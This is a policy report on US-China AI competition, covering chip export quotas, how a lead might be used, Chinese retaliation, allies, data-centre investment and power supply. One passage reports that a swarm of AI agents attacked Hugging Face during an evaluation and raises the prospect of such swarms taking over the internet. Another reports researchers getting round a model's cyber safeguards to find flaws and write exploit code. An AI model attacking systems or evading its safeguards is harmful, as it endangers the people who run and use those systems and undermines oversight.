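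Phillips-Robins and Tan accept that officials will get the number wrong, and say they should decide in advance which mistake they would rather make. They also warn against Moolenaar's suggestion of relying on a single estimate each year, because one error would distort a whole year of licences. If the quota is too low, Nvidia can sell more the following year, but if it is too high, the extra chips will already be in China by the time the government can cut later sales.

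## What the time gained would be used for

The value of a lead depends on how the United States uses it, whether it comes from a ban on chip sales, a quota or faster building at home. Supporters of controls propose four uses: reaching a decisive capability before China, repairing computer systems before attackers have equally good AI, slowing development for safety without letting China overtake, and bargaining with Beijing from a stronger position. These uses partly conflict. For example, if American companies spend three months of their lead on extra safety work, they have that much less time in any contest to be first.

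### Reaching a decisive capability first

The most ambitious plan is to build superintelligence, or something close to it, before China does. Its supporters hope for a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority so great that no rival could resist it or catch up. The plan relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. Suppose crossing some threshold triples the pace of research, and one country crosses it seven months before its rival. By the time the rival crosses it, the leader will have made progress that would have taken 21 months at the old pace. Its capability advantage will have tripled, although its lead is still seven months on the calendar.

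A government would then have to turn that advantage into lasting power before its rival caught up. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman write that Washington would have to decide whether to stop others from reaching the same capability. They don't say how it might do so, and some obvious methods, such as sabotaging Chinese data centres, could start a war.

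Paul Triolo thinks the danger would begin earlier. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he argues that neither government would know how close the other was, so fear of losing could lead either to consider attacking data centres first. Beijing might also move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips. This objection applies only if leaders believe the first country to get there wins everything. Beijing's reluctance to allow H200 imports in 2026 suggests it doesn't yet believe this, but its view could change quickly if American progress accelerated.

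### Eight possible worlds

How much a lead matters depends on how AI develops, and Sullivan and Feldman offer a way to organise the possibilities. They ask whether progress will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether breakthroughs will be hard or easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier or planning to follow. Two answers to each question give eight worlds:

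| World | Progress | Copying | China | Main advice for Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten controls as far as possible and mobilise |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Following | Protect the lead and slow down for safety |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Build defences against AI that spreads quickly |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Following | Decide how to use a brief lead |
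| Five | Levels off | Hard | Racing | Keep controls, but put AI to use widely |
| Six | Levels off | Hard | Following | Turn a comfortable lead into prosperity |
| Seven | Levels off | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad |
| Eight | Levels off | Easy | Following | Compete on deployment and scale |

In World One, whoever reaches superintelligence first could keep the advantage for a long time. Washington might consider a new Manhattan Project, and would restrict every layer of the chip supply chain and guard models and data centres against theft. A mutual agreement to slow down would be worth seeking, because both countries would fear losing control of their systems. But Sullivan and Feldman expect such an agreement to be fragile, since either side could gain a lot by cheating.

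The policy suited to World Seven is almost the opposite. Because copying is so easy, neither country can keep a breakthrough to itself, so they compete over whose systems the rest of the world uses. Washington would finance data centres abroad and might publish or widely license safe versions of its models. Export controls would do little and could even hurt by hindering American sales.

The evidence doesn't clearly show which world the United States is in. Chinese developers copy a great deal but remain months behind, and Beijing is encouraging ambitious models while turning away chips that would help to build them. Suppose someone thinks each of World One's three conditions is 60 per cent likely. If the conditions are independent, the chance of World One is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. That still makes it the most likely single world, but there is about a 78 per cent chance that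 the United States is in one of the others.

Sullivan and Feldman therefore want policymakers to prepare for the worst worlds even if they expect a milder one, and to ask which policies they could reverse. A ban on chip sales does fairly well by that standard, because Washington can lift a ban but can't recall chips that have been sold. But customers who have moved to Huawei may not come back.

### If superintelligence is not near

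Mark MacCarthy used the same framework to defend the H200 decision in a February 2026 commentary for Brookings. He wrote that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence were a few years away and required chips that only the United States had, because even a short delay could give America a permanent advantage. But he argued that scaling up models seemed to have "hit a wall" and that the leading models were becoming interchangeable, so controls would mainly shut American companies out of the largest chip market and leave it to Chinese ones.

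The conditional part of this argument is reasonable but incomplete. Without superintelligence, a few months' lead is worth less and lost sales matter more, which weakens the case for the strictest controls. But Sullivan and Feldman still consider controls valuable in World Five, where progress levels off and copying is hard, so MacCarthy's conclusion also depends on copying being easy. MacCarthy cites Zhipu's GLM-5 as evidence that it is, since the model relied on Chinese chips and had coding abilities similar to those of American tools. Military and cyber uses are further reasons for controls that don't depend on superintelligence.

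AI has continued to advance rapidly this year, contrary to the premise that progress had stalled. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors.

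Fast progress on software doesn't prove that superintelligence is close. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent one designed by humans, which they hadn't seen. The better model achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and the other achieved 2 per cent. MacCarthy's case for looser controls has lost its main factual support, but the case for World One still depends on a forecast.

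### Repairing defences first

Better computer security would be useful in any of the eight worlds. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model is very good at finding flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, access to the model helped Firefox fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, Beijing could have exploited such flaws before anyone fixed them.

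The time available for repairs seems to be several months to a year. Kimi K3 still did poorly on cyber tasks three months after Mythos Preview's launch, and by the projection given earlier, Chinese models will take 11 months to match Mythos Preview's general capability. That is plenty of time to fix a browser that updates itself, but much less adequate for a hospital or power station whose operators rarely replace old software.

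The best objection to using a lead for software repairs is that a model that finds flaws for defenders also finds them for attackers. Anthropic's paper quotes a Chinese security analyst who compared China to someone sharpening swords while the other side mounted a Gatling gun. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) says China's leaders fear that the United States could use advanced models against their networks, just as American officials fear Chinese attacks. A period that Washington considers time for repairs may therefore alarm Beijing. Repairs to widely used software also protect Chinese users, so sharing them could make this use of a lead less threatening.

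A lead over China also does not protect against American AI. Amodei's main example of danger is an attack that a swarm of OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during an evaluation. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's paper describes two versions of 2028 in which the American lead differs greatly. In the first, Washington has curbed chip smuggling, overseas chip rental, distillation and the sale of chipmaking tools, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. Democratic governments use that time to strengthen their cyber defences and set international rules for AI.

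In the second scenario, Washington has loosened its chip controls or left the gaps in them open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba also win customers in poorer countries with data centres that run cheap models on older chips. Anthropic has a commercial interest in more than the chip controls, since the policies behind the first scenario would also stop Chinese competitors from copying its models and help it sell abroad.

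Anthropic says it "may be possible" to secure the longer lead if governments act now. The paper cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China. By the formula used earlier, that would be a lead of 11 months if effective compute grows 14-fold a year. If Chinese developers learned of new methods as late as they reached new capabilities, only growth in compute would count in the formula, and the lead would be about 18 months. Even then, a 24-month lead would require America to have 25 times as much compute as China. The lower end of Anthropic's range therefore looks attainable with very effective controls, but the upper end probably also requires AI research tools that help the leader more than the follower.

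The scenarios also assume that a large lead would be used well. It is easy to imagine a third scenario for 2028 in which American companies are 18 months ahead but spend all of that time racing one another.

### Slowing down without letting China overtake

Amodei wants to use some of the lead to keep that race from moving faster than safety research. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time to learn how to control them. The September essay proposes embedded outside evaluators, limits that companies in democracies would agree on, with government support, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

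In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for US legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and evaluators, and meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that they might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has already delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It also keeps new frontier models out of most research on future models for 14 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

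Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he says authoritarian states "must not" build powerful AI first. Any slowdown must fit within the lead over China, which he estimates is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and his plan relies on export controls to preserve that lead.

If American companies produced two major models a year and each wait delayed their progress by its full length, waits of 60 to 90 days would set them back four to six months a year. If China kept up its present pace, a seven-month lead would disappear in roughly 14 to 21 months. This is close to a worst case, since researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

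China would also probably slow down somewhat, because its developers learn so much from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China's lag would roughly double, to 13 or 14 months, if it couldn't follow American work. The estimate builds on Institute for Progress research that puts the leading American developers' compute at about 16 times that of their Chinese counterparts. That advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese developers make up about half of it through distillation.

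If American companies held finished models back for another six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on compute or automated research would reduce the American lead, but ChinaTalk doubts they would eliminate it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down without first reaching an agreement with China.

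One difficulty is that Washington and American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the safeguards worked completely, America's lead would grow, but an American slowdown would no longer slow China. Without any copying, the waits in the example would use up a 14-month lead in 28 to 42 months, which might still be enough time for Amodei's purpose.

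Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that President Trump told American companies not to slow down. Others distrust Anthropic, the company proposing a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was already winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slower one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's own race to superintelligence encourages others to race, and that its safety standards are still inadequate.

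*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs, restrict dangerous research and verify compliance by tracking AI chips. Both countries could then slow down together without either needing a lead, but each would have to trust its ability to find the other's chips. Finding them may become harder as China makes more of its own.

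### Bargaining from strength

Anthropic argues that safety talks with China will go best when the United States has a large lead. In a close race, it says, companies in both countries would feel pressure to skip tests, and governments would hesitate to regulate those companies. Beijing might accept limits because it feared falling further behind, or because Washington offered something in return.

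The most obvious concession Washington could offer China is relief from export controls, but Amodei wants to keep the controls in place while negotiating. Washington would then be asking China to accept limits on AI while denying it the means to catch up. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry condemned Amodei's September essay, which also called for action against smuggling and overseas renting.

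Triolo goes further, arguing that American efforts to hold China back prevent any worldwide safety system, since none can work without China. MacCarthy would start with independent audits, which both countries could accept without settling who leads. Auditors would test all models, including Chinese open-weight ones, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Chinese models that passed would receive a certificate allowing them to compete in the American market.

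### US-China talks since May 2026

The diplomacy so far doesn't fully fit either side's theory. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged that, when Trump visited Beijing in May, China wanted more time and hoped to forestall new tariffs and export controls. That suggests the controls have some bargaining value, if Washington is willing to trade them.

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two governments established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both sides, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models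 before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes an understanding that neither country would launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would check compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI on 20 November, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details.

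Washington tightened its limits on rented chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and the leaders still reached their understanding. Triolo's fear that controls would prevent all cooperation therefore hasn't come true. But neither country has agreed to give up any capability, so there is no sign yet that the US has gained a major concession through its lead.

The Institute for Progress recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying them. That would test how much each side will disclose before either has to accept a limit. The presidents could next meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump says Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

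## What containment costs American competitiveness

The most familiar cost of containment is Nvidia's lost revenue in China, which matters little as long as other customers will buy everything the company can make. But controls can also provoke Chinese retaliation, take business from allies whose help Washington needs, and cut American AI companies off from their own customers. When chips are scarce, though, restricting sales to China can leave more of them for American developers.

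### Rare earths and the trade truce

China's strongest means of retaliation is its hold on minerals, above all rare earths, which are metals needed for powerful magnets, weapons and chipmaking machines. In 2024 it mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths and refined 91 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). China supplies only a little over 5 per cent of American chipmakers' equipment and materials, according to Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (2026), but a factory may have to stop if it lacks one cheap material that has no substitute.

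| Date | American action | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Wider controls on chip technology, including HBM | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Tariffs on most imports | Export controls on seven rare earths |
| May 2025 | Guidance against using Huawei's Ascend chips | Complete halt to rare-earth exports |
| September and October 2025 | Extension of blacklists to companies' subsidiaries | Controls on more rare earths |
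| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips abroad | Threat of countermeasures |

Containment isn't solely to blame for this, because the April 2025 measure was a response to tariffs. But many observers saw the December 2024 ban as retaliation for new chip controls, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* reports that the complete halt came after the Huawei guidance and affected buyers in every country.

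Trump and Xi agreed on a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China suspended its newest rare-earth controls, and Washington rolled back its extension of the blacklists. China would also end its investigations of Nvidia, Qualcomm and other American chip companies, according to Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes*. The White House said that new Chinese licences would in effect remove the April controls too, but Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025) reported that those controls stayed in place. China's rare-earth exports to the United States in the first half of 2026 were still about 20 per cent below their 2022–2024 average, according to customs data in Channel 24's *Торгова війна на паузі*.

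The threat had already changed American chip policy before the Busan meeting. When the administration allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. In Busan, Washington gave up a control that had been in force for only a month.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 paper from a research firm that specialises in China, expects fear of retaliation to keep Washington from committing fully to either strict controls or open dealing. The paper compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent:

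| Ratio in 2030 | Washington makes deals | Washington enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| China expands chip production slowly | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| China expands chip production quickly | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the earlier formula implies that strict enforcement would add five to six months to the American lead in the first row and two to three months in the second. The United States could forgo roughly that gain if the threat kept Washington making deals. Some of the loss would have other causes, since the president also wants chip sales for their own sake.

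The threat did not prevent the rental rule of November 2026, which seems to be hurting Chinese developers. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has said that its model training will slow (Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*). The day after the Commerce Department released the rule, Beijing promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). Yet a week later it extended the suspension of its December 2024 minerals ban until 27 January 2027. It had already extended the pause on rare-earth controls, but only until 10 January, when the wider truce expires. A separate ban on sales to American military users remains in force, according to Voice of America. Because the extensions are short, China can retaliate soon if the talks fail.

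Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a semiconductor supply shock. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others and so show how a chip shortage would affect car electronics and then cars. Epoch applied the method to a disruption in Taiwan and to a separation of the American and Chinese economies. Bloomberg Economics also estimates that China would lose more in a war over Taiwan, at 11 per cent of GDP compared with 6.6 per cent for the United States (Insurance Journal, 2026).

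Beijing therefore has good reason to avoid a general breakdown in chip supplies. But the 2.7 figure is a poor guide to a narrower dispute over minerals, where the United States depends on China. The historian Chris Miller says in World Journal's *「晶片戰爭」作者：AI供應鏈是美中下一個戰場* that China could also restrict gases for Taiwanese chip plants, printed circuit boards, and optical parts for AI servers. Miller thinks both governments believe their position has improved during the truce. If so, each may expect the other to back down first.

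AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* argues that American self-sufficiency in chips is unrealistic. It recommends mineral reserves, investment in the most critical capacity, and second suppliers whose materials chipmakers have approved in advance. Advance approval matters because chipmakers can't safely switch to an untested gas during a shortage. Reserves could help soonest, since new mines and refineries take years to build. Washington could also keep tariff disputes separate from chip controls, since retaliation over tariffs would leave it with less tolerance for retaliation over the controls.

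### What Washington asks of its allies

Washington needs allied governments' help to control exports of chipmaking tools and memory, because foreign companies make most of the products that are hardest to replace. China bought $49.3 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2025, out of worldwide sales of $135.1 billion, according to industry data in Exame's *IAs chinesas colam nas líderes* (2026). China was the largest market for the sixth year running. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

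The Dutch have already given up a lot of revenue. Washington began pressing them in 2018 to block sales of EUV machines to SMIC. Without that pressure, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, China would have received its first machine in 2019 and probably many more since, each costing over $100 million. The MATCH Act would also restrict sales of older machines and affect Japanese toolmakers such as Tokyo Electron. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung can't sell HBM to Chinese chip designers, and both run memory plants in China that depend on foreign tools. TSMC has to turn away some Chinese customers, and the November rule made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

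At worst, the toolmakers would lose all their Chinese orders. If orders from everywhere else then grew by 15 per cent a year, as the world market did in 2025, sales would take a little over three years to return to their 2025 level. The real loss should be smaller, because the controls do not cover some older equipment.

Allied companies and governments also have non-financial objections. In September 2024 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the restrictions looked increasingly economic and were becoming harder to present as a matter of national security. The MATCH Act would let Washington impose the restrictions itself if allies refused, which would take the decision away from the elected governments of the Netherlands and Japan. Chinese retaliation for American decisions also hurts allies. China's rare-earth halt in May 2025 affected them, and the Busan deal had to include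 a Chinese promise to let the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia resume shipments from its Chinese plants.

American companies have the opposite complaint, that any business they gave up would go to firms in allied countries. In ITIF's model of a complete break with China, firms from South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would pick up 80 per cent of the sales that American chip companies lost. The model covers chips, not chipmaking tools, but allied toolmakers would have the same incentive to take lost American sales. Controls that only the United States applies can cost its companies a lot of revenue without doing much harm to China.

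The H200 decision made the American request harder to defend. While the Commerce Department was licensing nearly 880,000 advanced American chips for China, members of Congress were promoting a bill to stop Dutch and Japanese companies from selling China machines that would help it make weaker chips. The H200 also contains high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a Korean company may sell memory that ends up at Alibaba inside an Nvidia product but may not sell the same memory to Huawei.

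A lithography machine helps China for longer than a shipment of chips does, so a government could reasonably sell chips and withhold machines. But allied ministers have to explain to their companies why the American company gets an exception. That would be easier if Washington limited American chip sales by a published rule, such as the compute ratio that Phillips-Robins and Tan propose.

Allies would also find controls easier to accept if they gained customers elsewhere. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that no single Western market can match China's protected home market and huge production capacity. It suggests that allied countries agree on security standards for parts of the AI supply chain and create a combined market without Chinese suppliers, large enough for their companies to invest. They could do this through the Pax Silica Declaration, an American-led agreement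 on AI supply chains. It had 14 signatories by April 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. But the new supply chains will take years to build, and the MATCH Act would give allies only 150 days to impose their restrictions.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for defending computer systems. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national's access to both, inside or outside the country. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably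 check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans.

The order used export controls to deal with an apparent safety problem. The order gave no details, but Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the attack code. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were sound, the order denied foreigners little they couldn't get from a Chinese company.

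Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, report misuse faster, and provide computing power for government tests. The Commerce Department kept the right to restore the licence requirement if the company breaks its promises or circumstances change, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

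The order made America's most capable public model unavailable for two and a half weeks. That is short compared with a lead of six or seven months, and Anthropic could presumably keep developing its next models, but the order also forced the company to shut out its own foreign researchers. The loss of trust may last longer. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. They advise such countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models as a backup. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, so the order, which was meant to protect American technology, gave foreign customers a reason to use Chinese models.

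*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations noted after the episode that lawmakers and regulators were still considering licences for foreign access to the strongest models. The case for such limits is stronger for a model like Mythos 5, whose cyber abilities no Chinese model could match, than for one with Fable 5's safeguards.

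Advance preparation would make these restrictions much less harmful. If a developer had already verified the customers of its most dangerous models, it could cut off a few customers without cutting off all of them. Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law. It has also proposed that companies and governments rate a newly found weakness by how much it helps an attacker, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on at least the first measure, which would have been a reason for a repair instead of a shutdown.

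### When China and American buyers want the same parts

Chips for China and chips for American data centres can compete for the same factory space, packaging and memory. An H200 carries 141 gigabytes of HBM, while Nvidia's more advanced B300 carries 288 gigabytes of the same generation. The B300 also uses two large logic dies where the H200 uses one. Two H200s therefore use about as much scarce memory and silicon as one B300, but the B300 is about a quarter faster than the pair at FP8 precision.

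If manufacturers could switch freely between the two chips, making 880,000 H200s for China would use enough memory for about 430,000 B300s, which provide as much compute as 1.1 million H100s. That is about 5 per cent of the compute Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. American buyers would give up slightly more compute than China gained. Both containment and out-competing therefore support restricting these sales, and Nvidia would lose little because it has other customers.

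The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have required exporters to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China, and to certify that they had no backlog of American orders. Microsoft, which stood to benefit as one of the largest buyers of AI chips, backed the bill. The Senate included it in its version of that year's defence legislation. Nvidia and the White House had it removed from the final text, and the next day President Trump announced the H200 sales.

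Nvidia argued that the bill would restrict competition worldwide to solve a problem that didn't exist, since sales to China took nothing from American customers. Huang called the bill detrimental to the United States, although he told senators in December 2026 that he didn't recall saying so, according to The Business Times. The claim that there was no shortage now looks wrong. Nvidia is counting on its order backlog to make up for business lost to the rental limits, which is possible only if other customers are waiting for the chips.

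The backlog test is easier to criticise. Large cloud companies order chips far in advance, so some American order will nearly always be waiting. The bill could therefore have banned all sales to China in practice, even of chips no American buyer wanted. A company could also have placed extra orders to keep a competitor's chips from being exported. A narrower test would apply only when a particular export delays a particular American delivery.

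The conditions in the Commerce Department's January 2026 rule on the H200 come close to that. How well they work depends on whether officials can check a company's production plans, which matters more now that Nvidia has restarted production rather than only selling existing stock. The conflict should ease as American buyers move to Nvidia's Rubin chips, which use a newer manufacturing process and a newer generation of HBM. It won't disappear, because the same few companies make both generations of memory and have to split their factory capacity between the two.

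## Investment in data centres, electricity, chip plants and research

Keeping scarce chips for American buyers helps the United States only if those buyers have data centres with enough electricity to run them. American companies are paying for most of these data centres themselves, on a scale that Chinese companies cannot match. But money alone doesn't speed up permits or the construction of power lines, and companies have little reason to pay for spare chip plants or for research that anyone can use.

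### The gap in money

Kyle Chan of Brookings told the House committee on China in April that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 (Chan, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). By autumn their plans had risen to about $745 billion, based on company figures in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The total is rough because Microsoft and Meta include finance leases and Amazon does not (*Hyperscaler Capex Guidance Passes $700B for 2026*, 2026). Some of the spending is not for AI.

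Alibaba, by comparison, planned to invest $53 billion over three years. It has since sped up, spending about $7.5 billion in the three months to September, and wants more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Tencent spent about $12 billion in the same three months, more than in all of 2025. Amazon's plan averages $55 billion a quarter.

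Broader comparisons show a similar gap. In the table below, the spending forecasts come from the ratings firm Moody's and the capacity figures from the International Energy Agency, both reported by Caixin Global (2026). The start-up funding figures come from Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (2026), which warns that its two figures use different methods. The revenue figures come from Epoch AI research summarised by 张 (2026) in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*.

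| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by leading technology companies, 2026 | Over $785 billion (six companies) | $140–165 billion |
| AI start-up funding, January to March 2026 | $172 billion (three companies) | $16.2 billion (all start-ups) |
| Annualised AI revenue, September 2026 | $105 billion (two companies) | $11 billion (six companies) |
| Data-centre capacity, end of 2025 | 52 gigawatts | 28 gigawatts |
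| Data-centre capacity expected in 2030 | 100 gigawatts | 67 gigawatts |

Chinese investment in data centres may be growing faster than American investment, even as the gap in dollars widens. Rhodium Group estimated that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese ones in 2025, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. Rhodium's estimates for 2026, reported in 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), are $800 billion for American companies and $139 billion for Chinese ones, a ratio of less than six to one. Different definitions may explain part of the change, but Moody's also expects Chinese spending to more than double in 2026.

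The revenue gap affects how long each side can keep spending. The American figure covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, and the six Chinese companies together earn about a tenth as much. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so it is unreliable for companies growing this fast. The figures for Alibaba and ByteDance also mostly leave out AI income outside model access. Chinese models are much cheaper to use. A typical task costs $0.04 to $0.50 on most leading Chinese models, compared with $2 to $4 on Anthropic's best.

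Publishing a model's parameters makes it even harder to earn money from the model. In August, Zhipu put GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, and released the parameters on the same day. Within 20 days, 26 other companies were selling access to the model, and Zhipu's share of its use there had fallen from 88 to 22 per cent. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8 per cent of what customers spend on its models.

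Private investment figures, such as those in Stanford's AI Index, exaggerate the American advantage because they leave out much of the Chinese state's money. Rhodium found that state funds supplied about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026. In chips and servers, state-backed investors supplied 47 per cent and banks, most of them state-owned, another 14 per cent. Even so, the state's money falls far short of closing the gap. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that Beijing's $295 billion data-centre plan repeats an official projection from January 2025. Over five years, that is about $59 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026.

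Beijing also spends mainly on hardware. Rhodium's Logan Wright doubts that Beijing will directly fund the companies developing frontier models, according to TVN24's *Chińskiej AI przybywa klientów ale to Amerykanie pokazują jak tą technologię komercjalizować* (2026).

### What delays an American data centre

China's clearest advantage is in electricity. A large data centre might draw 500 megawatts, as much as a mid-sized gas power station produces. Building one takes about two years, but connecting it to enough power can take much longer.

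A company planning a data centre first asks the local utility for a connection. Engineers then study whether the lines and substations can carry the extra load on the hottest day of the year, even with a major line out of service. If they can't, the company has to wait for upgrades. In 2024 the utility serving northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, warned that connecting big new sites could take up to seven years.

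Grid upgrades need equipment that is scarce. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025. A company can try to avoid the grid by building its own gas plant, but by the end of 2025 GE Vernova, a leading turbine maker, had sold nearly all its output through 2028. New power stations that will sell to the grid also have to wait for a connection. Those completed in 2023 had typically taken almost five years from their first connection request, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

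The company also needs local zoning approval and, if it burns gas, an air-pollution permit. A new power line across several states may need each state's consent. Residents often object to the noise, the water use or the prospect of higher electricity bills. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted $98 billion of projects that opponents had blocked or delayed in three months of 2025. Many of these steps can run in parallel, so a data centre opens sooner only if the slowest step is sped up.

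### How much China's electricity helps

China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, by Chan's figures, and about 80 per cent of it was solar and wind. The United States added about 53 gigawatts, its most since 2002. Solar and wind plants run well below capacity most of the time, but if China's new ones average a sixth of their capacity, they will supply some 72 gigawatts, more than all American data centres could draw at once.

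The United States is short mainly of reliable power where data centres need it. If data-centre capacity grows from 52 to 100 gigawatts by 2030, it will need a little under 10 gigawatts more each year, a fraction of the generating capacity the country already adds annually. But much of that new capacity is solar and may be far from the data centres. Some of it must also supply other users and replace old plants that close.

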